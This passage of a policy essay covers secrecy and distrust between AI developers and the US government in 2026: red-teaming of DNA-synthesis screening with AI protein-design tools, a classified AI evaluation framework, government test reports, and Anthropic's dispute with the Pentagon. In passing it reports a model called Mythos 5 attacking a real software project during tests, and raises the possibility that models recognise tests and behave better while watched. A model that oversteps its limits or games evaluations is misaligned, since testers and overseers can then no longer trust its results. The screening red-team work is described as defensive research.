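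Asilomar succeeded partly because its organisers concentrated on accidents, which were an easier problem, and left biological weapons off the agenda. Scientists did not want dangerous microbes to escape from their own laboratories, so they had good reason to follow the rules, and the agencies that funded their research could later insist on them. Better containment cannot stop someone from using a published paper to cause harm. Soviet scientists took part in the meeting while their government was building a secret weapons programme that would use the new techniques.

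### Screening orders for DNA

Laboratories usually order long pieces of DNA by sending the sequence to a company that manufactures them. A customer could in theory order part of a dangerous virus or the gene for a toxin. In 2009, five of the largest manufacturers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed to check the customer and the sequence before filling an order. The consortium could expel a member but had no power over companies that never joined. Checking costs money and can delay orders, so a company that skips it can charge less and deliver sooner.

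The checks also had a technical weakness, because screening software mostly looks for sequences that resemble known dangerous ones. In late 2023 Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft began to study whether AI protein-design tools could redesign a toxin so that the software no longer recognised it. Working entirely on computers, they generated more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern and tested them on four screening programs. Many went undetected. *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* (2026) notes that for certain proteins, variants always evaded at least one of the systems tested.

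Horvitz treated the gap like a software flaw. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* describes how he asked the company's security staff how they handle such flaws and brought in the heads of two large DNA manufacturers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies. Makers of screening software also joined. The group had to decide whom it could safely tell, and reasoned that a specialist who could repeat the experiment within a few hours might as well be included. The partners worked in confidence for ten months on ways to test and repair the programs. They published in *Science* in October 2025, once most of the repairs were in use. The improved software caught 97% of the variants most likely to work as toxins.

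The danger from the other 3% is uncertain. If the software misses 3% of such variants at random, a person who orders two of them will still set off at least one alarm about 99.9% of the time, but that helps only if somebody follows it up. The researchers never made the toxins, so they couldn't say how many of the variants would have worked. According to *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026), a later laboratory study using harmless proteins suggests that current AI tools struggle to change a protein enough to evade the repaired software while keeping the protein working.

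For that paper the team gave the repaired programs a harder test, about 700,000 short fragments cut from 5,505 of the earlier sequences. Two of the four programs did well on fragments as short as 50 nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA, and newer versions of the other two did better than before. However, the team used only sequences that at least three of the four programs had caught in the first study, so the test shows little about sequences that two or more had missed. Wittmann and colleagues expect this kind of screening to become less effective as AI design improves. They want software that can predict what a protein does, but none is ready for use.

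The *Science* paper also solved the problem that officials had failed to solve in 2012. The authors gave their sensitive data and code to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva. According to Microsoft Research's *When AI Meets Biology* (2025), researchers who want the material tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and how they plan to use it. A committee of biosecurity experts decides on each request, and approved researchers sign an agreement that may forbid them to pass the material on. IBBIS sorts the material into several tiers by how dangerous it is. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to fund this indefinitely, and the rules provide for releasing the data if the risk fades and for a successor if IBBIS closes. The authors used the same arrangement for the 2026 paper.

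They had some advantages over the flu researchers. They planned for restricted access before publication, and the people who most needed the details were a few software makers and manufacturers, many of them already on the team. They also didn't have to deal with an agreement on virus samples. Most importantly, they could repair the fault, so secrecy had to last only until the new software was in place. Nobody could have made the world's population immune to a new flu in ten months. NSABB had similarly suggested in 2012 that delay may be appropriate until countermeasures are widely available.

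On 5 November 2026, the US government issued a policy that requires scientists with federal life-sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA only from approved suppliers. The suppliers must check their customers and screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more with software that NIST has verified. Scientists who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be barred from more for up to five years, and the violation can count against their whole university. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* welcomes the policy but notes that it excludes privately funded laboratories. Suppliers that serve only those laboratories have little reason to pay for screening. Major American manufacturers have therefore endorsed a law that would cover the whole market, including competitors that now save money by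 skipping the checks.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. But Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the policy covers new DNA-making machines but not the many already in laboratories, and that people can alter pathogens without ordering DNA. NIST has to do most of the work without an assured budget. Foreign manufacturers are outside American jurisdiction, though *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that many may adopt the rules to keep their American customers.

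### How AI compares

Leaving aside open-weight models, frontier AI resembles these cases most in how few companies are involved. The developers share some dangers, such as theft by a foreign state, but each can gain from a rival's trouble. They have no single body they all trust with their secrets, though government testers and the Frontier Model Forum each fill part of that role. Most of all, they lack an enforcer, since American developers share findings and submit models for testing voluntarily.

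| Case | Few actors | Shared danger | Enforcer | Trusted intermediary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission research, 1939 | Yes | Disputed | None | None |
| Fission research, 1940 | Yes | Yes, because of the war | Journal editors | Breit's committee |
| Nuclear plants after 1979 | Fairly few | Yes, including the cost of accidents | Regulator and insurers | INPO |
| Gene transfer, 1975 | Fairly few | Yes, for accidents | Research funders, afterwards | The scientists who organised Asilomar |
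| Bird flu papers, 2011–12 | Two teams, but many who needed the details | Disputed | None over the journals | None in time |
| DNA screening | A few large firms and many small ones | Yes | None at first; US research funders from 2026 | The consortium and IBBIS |
| Frontier AI, 2026 | Yes, apart from open-weight models | Partly | Weak in the US | Partly |

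## How does secrecy hinder cooperation?

The DNA-screening researchers shared a dangerous detail only with people who could fix the flaw, and published once most of the fixes were in use. Secrecy around frontier AI is harder to manage because three kinds of secrecy often apply to the same information.

Governments classify information to protect their sources, methods and plans. This shuts out everyone without a clearance, including most of a developer's staff, and sometimes allied officials too. Companies keep information confidential to protect their inventions, their customers' privacy and their position in lawsuits, so competitors, the public and often the government can't see it. People also withhold dangerous details, such as how to exploit an unpatched flaw, to protect possible victims. This keeps the details from attackers, but also from researchers who might check the finding or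 help fix the flaw.

Suppose a government tester finds that an unreleased model can break into a common make of router. The developer regards the model's abilities as a trade secret, the tester measured them with a classified benchmark, and the flaw is dangerous until the router's maker fixes it. The maker urgently needs to know, but the tester may first need the developer's consent, an agency's approval and a private way to pass on the details.

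### One warning, from agency to engineer

Imagine that the NSA intercepts a message showing that a foreign intelligence service has taken over the account of a contractor that maintains the cooling equipment at a developer's data centre. The NSA's analyst marks the report top secret, because the foreign service could work out from the report which of its messages the NSA is reading.

An AI developer's head of security needs a clearance to read a classified threat report, and the company can't grant one. A government agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor the applicant, and investigators then check the person's history. In early 2025, the fastest 90% of top-secret cases took roughly eight months on average. An intruder could copy a model's weights much sooner, so a clearance helps only if the person already has it when the warning arrives.

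Many of the people who know a developer's systems best may not qualify for security clearances, which normally go only to citizens. MacroPolo, an American think tank, found that 38% of leading AI researchers working in the United States in 2022 had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. It identified leading researchers by their papers at a major conference. Where people studied is only a rough guide to citizenship, and these figures are four years old.

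A reader with a security clearance must also have a "need to know", meaning that their job requires this particular report. The agency has to judge this from outside the company. It may not know who manages the cooling contractor's account, and asking around could reveal the secret.

The head of security then reads the report in a secure room, where phones are forbidden. If the company has no such room, the head of security has to travel to a government building and return without notes. The head of security can't tell an uncleared engineer what the report contained. Suddenly blocking the one account could also alert the foreign service, so the agency may want to help decide how the company responds.

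Alternatively, the agency can write a sanitised version for uncleared readers, as the Treasury does for banks. Somebody has to draft it, and the agency that collected the intelligence has to approve the wording. In this example, the three readers might end up with the following:

| Reader | What they know | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| NSA analyst | The account, the foreign service and how the agency found out | Nothing on the company's network |
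| Cleared head of security | The account and the foreign service | Order checks without giving the reason |
| Uncleared engineer | State hackers are targeting data-centre suppliers | Review every supplier's account |

The engineer can act fastest but knows least, and can't tell whether the warning justifies a weekend's work. But the engineer doesn't need to know how the NSA found out, which is the most sensitive part. An instruction such as "Disable this account today" would be enough. An agency could prepare by deciding in advance which kinds of facts it can release at once, such as account names and network addresses, and who at each company should get them.

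Developers have good reason to put up with some secrecy. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists classified intelligence and secure computing among the things no private company can replicate.

### The unpublished framework

Secrecy also covers the rules for government testing. Under Executive Order 14409, the benchmark for hacking ability and the threshold for a "covered frontier model" are classified. The framework that governs how developers and agencies work together is unclassified. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). When the administration finished the framework at the start of August, a White House official said the government wouldn't "broadcast" things to everyone just because they were unclassified.

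White House staff went through the framework with companies on 4 August. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended. Uninvited firms learned about the framework from leaks. One leak, published in Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), described a covered model as a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks, but the framework didn't clearly define either term. A company a few months behind the leaders therefore can't easily tell whether its next model will be covered.

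Secrecy may weaken the government's voluntary review of AI models. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported industry fears that firms that weren't briefed won't volunteer for a review they know so little about. The government would then miss their models. Critics quoted in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) also warned that Washington might be quietly deciding who gets a head start.

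The choice of trusted partners is the most valuable thing the framework controls, and nobody has published the criteria. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) put the number of organisations with access at roughly 100 in August. Good connections matter more when nobody knows the criteria. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) notes that one law firm was already advising companies to approach the agencies "proactively" to improve their chances. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) describes a more alarming hypothetical, in which a president gives only one party's national committee early access before an election. There is no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders would have trouble finding out if it did.

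*Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House in September to publish the framework. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. It received 132 pages that month, but they revealed the framework only "very partly", according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the White House's cyber office later declined to produce key documents despite an agreement with the group.

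In October, outsiders still couldn't answer basic questions about the framework. In *The Many Open Questions*, Adam Conner (2026) of the Center for American Progress asks which models it covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

### Can allied governments see the models?

Britain has the most at stake in foreign access, because UK AISI often tests American models before release and shares its access with Britain's intelligence agencies. In August it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that the European Union declined to comment and Britain didn't respond when asked.

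Events since then don't show whether the framework has reduced sharing. UK AISI tested OpenAI's Astra in September, so sharing didn't stop altogether. But UK AISI didn't get Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 before release, possibly because of the framework, a separate government request or Anthropic's own decision. Access can also end suddenly, as it did in June, when the US government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable 5. Brennan Center (2026) called that episode chaotic.

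The classified threshold causes less trouble for Britain than for most countries. American and British intelligence agencies have shared secrets since the Second World War, so the NSA can tell GCHQ where it set the threshold, if it wants to. The European Commission isn't part of that arrangement, and neither are hospitals and banks in Britain or the EU, which may run software that a covered model can break into. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence institute RUSI, describes the question of who may use these models as moving quietly out of open politics.

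An ally that can't see the results of an American test has to repeat the test or do without them. Repeating it costs money and gives one more group access to a powerful model with its safeguards off. But it can also reveal errors that a single tester would miss, so some duplication is worthwhile.

### The halt to CAISI's reports

CAISI used to publish some of its findings. In June 2026, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told it to pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration implemented the executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* story based on unnamed sources. The story linked the order to growing concern that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and sharing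 the results inside the government.

The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* reported that the department also took down the page describing its testing agreements with Microsoft, Google and xAI. Journalists had already covered the announcement, so removing it protected very little.

The halt was not complete. On 23 July, CAISI (2026) and UK AISI published their test of the Chinese model Kimi K3. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack, while the most capable American models reached 28.5. The text didn't name the American models and gave their results as a group average. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, still described the centre as having stopped publishing its research. By then the administration had renamed the centre CAISSI, with "Super Intelligence" in its title, according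 to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026).

Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman writing to the commerce secretary, cited reports that CAISI had also stopped publishing on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, work that President Trump's AI Action Plan had asked for. Fear of helping attackers would not explain this, because learning that a chatbot avoids a political subject is of no use to a hacker.

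Both Democrats and Republicans have made this complaint. In *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), Republican Senator Ted Budd points out that CAISI's published work on security flaws in DeepSeek's models helped businesses avoid unsafe products. Businesses could not have used those findings if only officials had been allowed to read them.

### The case for secrecy

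There are good reasons to keep parts of a test secret. A developer that knows the questions can train its model on them, and the score then shows little about what the model can do with new problems. This can happen by accident, because developers train models on text from the internet, which may include a published test. The model may also recognise the test later and behave better than usual. If the threshold is published, a developer in a hurry might train its model to score just below it, because a covered model is subject to up to 30 days of government access.

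Findings can also help attackers. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that criminals could use detailed, published tests of hacking ability to evaluate and improve their own systems. If the NSA built its benchmark from attacks it has seen or used, foreign intelligence services could also learn from the questions what the NSA knows. Criminals who read that a closed model fails to refuse a certain kind of request know which model to try until the developer fixes it.

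The harm a report does depends on what readers could find out without it. The Kimi K3 report disclosed that the model's safeguards hadn't stopped it from attempting attacks, and that it had completed the simulated network attack once in ten attempts. Criminals could have used these results to choose a model. But Moonshot AI was about to release the weights, so criminals could soon have tested the model themselves, whereas a company considering adopting it might never have run such a test.

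Confidentiality also makes developers more willing to take part, just as it made nuclear plant operators more willing to take part in INPO's inspections. A developer is more likely to hand over an unfinished model if the model's faults won't be made public.

These arguments are convincing for test questions, unrepaired weaknesses and probably the exact threshold. They also apply to some of the framework, such as the details of how agencies store a borrowed model. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), which asks for the framework to be published, allows that there may be legitimate reasons to withhold some portions. It is much harder to see how an attacker would benefit from knowing what makes a company eligible as a trusted partner or how a developer can dispute a decision.

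### What developers keep to themselves

Developers also withhold information from the government. They keep their training methods secret because a competitor could copy them. This can leave testers unable to explain what they find, as happened when UK AISI investigated Mythos 5's attack on a software project. Developers have a better reason to keep users' conversations private, because customers didn't agree to let an intelligence agency read them. The nuclear classifier shows that invented examples can sometimes be used instead of real conversations.

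The government may know least about how companies use their models before release. At the August meeting, officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. Test results from an early version may not apply to the finished one, but late submission means a company could use a powerful model internally for months before any agency sees it. OpenAI and Anthropic used unreleased models to find the undisclosed weaknesses in encryption, and the government learned of the weaknesses because the companies chose to report them. In October, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

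Companies worry that a competitor might use the Freedom of Information Act to get information they gave the government. The risk is fairly small because the act exempts trade secrets, and in 2019 the Supreme Court read the exemption broadly enough to cover most business information that a company normally keeps private and gives to an agency in confidence. Leaks and hackers are a greater danger.

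Academics and other outside researchers usually see less than the agencies do. They generally work with the public version of a model, with its safeguards on, and don't see the scores from the developer's safety filters. Developers have some reason to limit access, because a university laboratory is easier to steal from than a government one. But as a result, hardly anyone can check what the companies and agencies tell each other. If developers were building or testing harmful capabilities, "we wouldn't know", Aya Ibrahim said in a magazine interview that appears in AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*.

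### Would the proposed remedies work?

De Mooy proposes a public standard with secret tests. Export controls have worked this way for decades. The government publishes limits, such as encryption key length or chip speed, so that companies know which products need a licence, but it keeps its assessment methods classified.

Hacking ability is harder to measure than the key length of encryption. Earlier rules and bills set a threshold for the amount of computing used in training, often 10^26 operations, because developers know that amount in advance. De Mooy warns that companies can design a model to stay just under such a threshold, and that later training can make it much more capable with little extra computing. She would therefore use a public threshold only to decide which models need a closer look, and would judge those models with secret tests.

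The agencies could also describe the ability itself. The Kimi K3 report did this without revealing the answers. It described a simulated company network of about 20 machines that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to break into. UK AISI also publishes its results for named models, with an outline of its methods. A public rule could, for example, cover any model that completes an attack of that difficulty in at least half its attempts.

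Such a rule would also have to set the number of attempts. A model that succeeds 40% of the time in the long run has a 37% chance of succeeding in at least half of ten attempts, so luck could easily make it "covered". With 100 attempts, that chance falls to about 3%. Companies could argue about such a rule before it applied to them, which they can't do with a secret one.

Warnings would reach companies faster if more of their staff had security clearances. The Institute for Progress wants the government to clear key staff more quickly, and a few people per developer could help considerably if they had a secure room nearby. Uncleared engineers would still get instructions without reasons. The public would also remain uninformed, because cleared staff risk prosecution if they reveal what they read.

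The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director helps to set the standard for covered models and also decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It recommends that the Defense Department bring in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and cleared experts, and they don't depend on AI developers for money. But they do depend on the government, and the NSA is part of the Defense Department, so they are better placed to catch a technical error than to resist pressure from above. Outsiders would also have to trust the centres' conclusions without being able to check them. The outside experts who approved the Clipper chip's secret cipher were right, but they persuaded few of the chip's critics.

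Under the same proposal, NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does, such as running a power grid. Publishing the criteria would be cheap and would let a rejected company check whether officials had followed them.

Reports to Congress could cover much of what can't be made public. De Mooy wants the government to publish unclassified yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided, as well as a prompt public notice whenever a review leads to a restriction. With so few developers, readers could probably guess which company each figure referred to. This is a minor drawback, since customers notice anyway when a model is late or disappears. The intelligence agencies already publish yearly figures on some of their most sensitive surveillance, so they have experience reporting the number of secret decisions without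 revealing the details.

Members of Congress can read classified reports too, but they depend on the agencies to send them. De Mooy therefore proposes that a missed report trigger a notice to an inspector general or Congress, and that repeated failures end the programme unless Congress renews it. An executive order is a weak basis for these duties because a president can withdraw it. MeriTalk reported that senators wrote to the administration in August asking instead for "a public, durable, and technically grounded framework" in law.

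## Why do the two sides distrust each other?

When an agency tells an engineer to disable an account but can't say why, it is asking the engineer to trust it. Many people at AI companies are reluctant to do so, and many officials are just as wary of the companies. Some of the reasons for this distrust predate frontier AI.

### What developers remember

In June 2013 the *Guardian* and the *Washington Post* published slides that Edward Snowden had taken from the NSA. They described PRISM, a programme through which the agency obtained emails, chats and files from nine American internet companies, including Microsoft, Google and Apple. One slide mentioned collection "directly from the servers". The companies denied giving such access. A federal privacy board later described a narrower process in which the government sent a company an identifier, such as the email address of a foreigner it believed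 to be abroad, and the company had to hand over that account's messages. A secret court approved the general rules each year but not each target. Yahoo fought an earlier version of these orders, lost, and complied when the government threatened it with fines of $250,000 a day, a threat that became public only in 2014.

Officials can fairly reply that PRISM had a legal basis, that its targets were foreigners, and that Congress has renewed the law behind it more than once. The companies were angrier that October, when the *Post* reported that the NSA and Britain's GCHQ were also tapping the private cables between Google's and Yahoo's data centres outside the United States. The agencies had bypassed the companies even though the companies had been obeying court orders.

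An AI developer's records can be more revealing than email, since people ask chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles. A developer might reasonably worry that an agency it invited to protect those records would learn how to collect them. Foreign customers have more to fear, because American law protects them less from surveillance by American agencies. The EU's highest court struck down agreements on sending personal data to the United States in 2015 and again in 2020, largely because of that surveillance.

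Google's staff had a different worry in 2018, which was the company's work for the military. The Pentagon had started Project Maven the year before to use AI to pick out people and vehicles in drone footage, and Google was supplying software for it. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter that began, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." About a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, a promise it dropped in February 2025.

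Google had described its Maven work as non-offensive, but software that identifies a truck for an analyst can also help a bomber target it. In 2024 an American military official said Maven, by then built by other companies, had helped find targets for air strikes in the Middle East. Agencies given access to models for safety tests could similarly start using them for other purposes, particularly the NSA, which also wants models for its own work.

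### How the government decides to keep a flaw secret

The NSA's two jobs conflict most directly over software flaws. Reporting a flaw to the software's maker makes everyone who uses the software safer, but keeping it secret lets the agency break into foreign systems that run it. Cryptographers who remember Dual_EC_DRBG, the random number generator with a probable backdoor, don't assume that the agency will choose to protect them.

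The US government settles these conflicts through the vulnerabilities equities process. The White House published its rules in November 2017:

1. An agency that learns of a new, unpublished flaw reports it to a secretariat, which the NSA runs, and recommends telling the maker or keeping the flaw secret.
2. The secretariat alerts the other agencies within one business day. They have five business days to agree or object.
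3. If they disagree, they have seven business days to reach a consensus. After that, a board from ten departments and agencies votes.
4. If the board decides to disclose, the government tries to tell the maker within seven business days. If it decides to keep the flaw, it reconsiders a year later.

The board weighs how widely people use the software, how much harm an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and what intelligence it could provide. The Commerce and Treasury departments have votes, so the intelligence agencies can lose a vote. But the rules allow exemptions for flaws that an agency received under a secrecy agreement with a foreign government or a company.

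Outsiders can't judge the results from the published figures. The government said it disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, including ten it had earlier decided to keep secret, but it did not say how many it was still withholding. The NSA reportedly used one flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years and warned Microsoft only after somebody had stolen its tool for exploiting the flaw. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, but that May criminals used the tool in WannaCry, a worm that spread to about 150 countries and forced British hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments.

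AI weakens the case for keeping flaws secret. A 2017 RAND study estimated that outsiders discover about 6% of a stockpile of secret flaws each year. At that rate, a flaw kept for three years has roughly a one-in-six chance of being found by someone else. If AI raised the rate to 20% a month, the chance would be 93% within a year, and a yearly review would usually come too late.

### What officials hold against the companies

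Military officials fear depending on a tool whose maker can limit its use. They cite Google's withdrawal from Maven and Elon Musk's refusal in 2022 to extend Starlink, his satellite internet service, to Crimea for a Ukrainian attack on the Russian fleet. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but argues that it can't embed itself in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces, but they have no say over a company's chief executive.

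Officials also have reason to doubt that the companies can keep secrets. Few developers have shown that they could stop a state from stealing their models. When an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023, the company told its staff but not the FBI, because it didn't think the intruder was working for a foreign government. The public found out more than a year later. Other governments have the same complaint, because the Australian government waited a long time to hear about the Medicare breach.

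Some of the developers' money comes from abroad. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has invested in Anthropic, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed fund, has invested in OpenAI. The *New York Times* has reported that Persian Gulf states are among those spying on AI companies. A minority shareholder doesn't get to see model weights, but it may learn about the company's plans and finances, and a company that wants more money from that shareholder has a reason to please it.

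Finally, a developer's warning about its own model also advertises the model. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its text generator GPT-2 because it feared misuse, then released it nine months later after finding no strong evidence of misuse. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it wanted rules its smaller competitors couldn't afford to follow. Developers do stand to gain from their warnings, but that doesn't make the warnings false. Mozilla's repairs to Firefox confirmed that Mythos Preview finds real flaws, and government testers can measure models' hacking ability themselves.

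### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began over two sentences in a contract. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic passed an 18-month vetting process for a top-secret facility clearance, and in July 2025 it won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. For a time Claude was the only AI tool the Pentagon allowed in classified settings, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026).

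Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed the military to analyze foreign intelligence and even conduct offensive hacking, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits, because it couldn't see the military's prompts or change a model once the military had it.

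In the autumn of 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to make lethal decisions, and that surveillance law was not written with AI in mind. For example, agencies can lawfully buy many Americans' location records from data brokers. Reading them all used to take more analysts than any agency had, but a model could use them to assemble a profile of each person.

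The department held that it, not its suppliers, decides how to use what it buys within the law. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, said Anthropic had proposed in December that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception. An officer under attack would hardly want to wait for a company's permission, though Anthropic may have meant the proposal as flexibility.

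Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, which media reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president in January 2026. Anthropic called this a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department that the company did not object to that use.

On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the limits. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since one implied that the company was a danger and the other that it was indispensable. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

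The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to do so. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company, even business unrelated to defence. He signed the formal papers on 3 March. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei a revised contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

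The order also reached agencies that had no part in the dispute. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which had helped Anthropic build its nuclear classifier, told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's AI and sent the company stop-work orders. It isn't clear whether the classifier was affected.

### Two courts, two laws

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company sued in two courts on 9 March. Lin suspended the measures in her case on 26 March. The appeals court in Washington, the only court that could hear challenges under the other law, declined on 8 April to do the same while the country was at war. Anthropic therefore remained excluded from Pentagon contracts but could work with other agencies, and defence contractors could use Claude for other customers, MeriTalk reported.

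Their final rulings also went opposite ways:

| | San Francisco, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A procurement law on national-security systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct counts as a risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product to deny its function |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for public criticism | The department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
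| Advance notice | Anthropic was entitled to it | Notice afterwards was enough |
| Result | Struck down one designation and blocked the wider bans | Left the other designation in force |

In Lin's court, the government dropped its most alarming claim, that Anthropic could switch Claude off during an operation, and argued instead that the company might tamper with a future version. Lin replied that the department and its cloud providers test each new model before using it, and that officials had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Only the government's distrust still set Anthropic apart, and Lin traced that distrust to the company's statements in the press.

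The majority in Washington was less reassured by testing. It answered that the department can't rely on AI systems "that remain trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The department will eventually need a new version, and Anthropic's training shapes what that version will refuse to do. The judges accepted that Anthropic's intentions were "noble" but held that the 2018 law doesn't require a bad motive. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the judges worried an over-restricted model might shut down unexpectedly during an important operation.

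Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside the law's other verbs, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it meant deceptive acts, whereas Anthropic had stated its limits openly. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The majority was right that nobody can fully test a model. A developer could in principle hide a refusal that appears only in rare circumstances. But the same risk applies to every developer's model, so it's a better argument for testing and backup suppliers than for excluding one company.

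Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. In its petition, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear the case because the court has overturned rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018.

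Meanwhile, by early May the Pentagon had agreements with seven companies other than Anthropic, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to use their AI in classified systems. In September it was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

Yet in April the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, had reportedly begun using Mythos, and senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss collaborating on it. Lin noted that the government had offered no evidence to explain why it wanted such projects with a company it called an intolerable risk. The government could argue that a model used to find flaws isn't operating in the middle of a battle, so a sudden refusal would do little harm. The simplest explanation is that officials wanted the best hacking model and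 didn't seriously expect Anthropic to sabotage it.

### New rules for contracts

In June, NSPM-11, the national-security memorandum on AI, made the Pentagon's position general policy. Vendors need the government's prior approval to disable, degrade or modify an AI system that the armed forces depend on, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*. Agencies must also prepare to bring in models from several vendors quickly, so that no single company can hold them up.

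According to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, the memorandum directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with its policies. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that officials can waive the rule for at most a year and must report each waiver to the president's science and national-security advisers.

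The ban on switching a system off changes little for a developer that hands over a fixed copy of its model, since Anthropic couldn't switch its copy off anyway. But it could cause trouble if a developer discovers that a model already in military use behaves dangerously, as Mythos 5 did when it attacked a real software project during UK AISI's tests. The developer would need the government's approval to withdraw the model from the military, however urgent the fault.

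In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, thinks the memorandum settles who controls a deployed system but not who decides what it may be used for. He wants Congress to write the limits on surveillance into law. In the same piece, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, finds much of the policy sensible and close to the Biden administration's, but doubts that many people will trust this White House to carry it out.

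The memorandum also removed some of the reassurance developers had. The Biden policy it replaced came with a framework that prohibited certain uses of AI and required extra checks on others. EPIC, a privacy group, objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the new policy has no equivalent. When government policy rules out fewer uses, a developer has more reason to insist on its own limits.

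### What the companies' staff think

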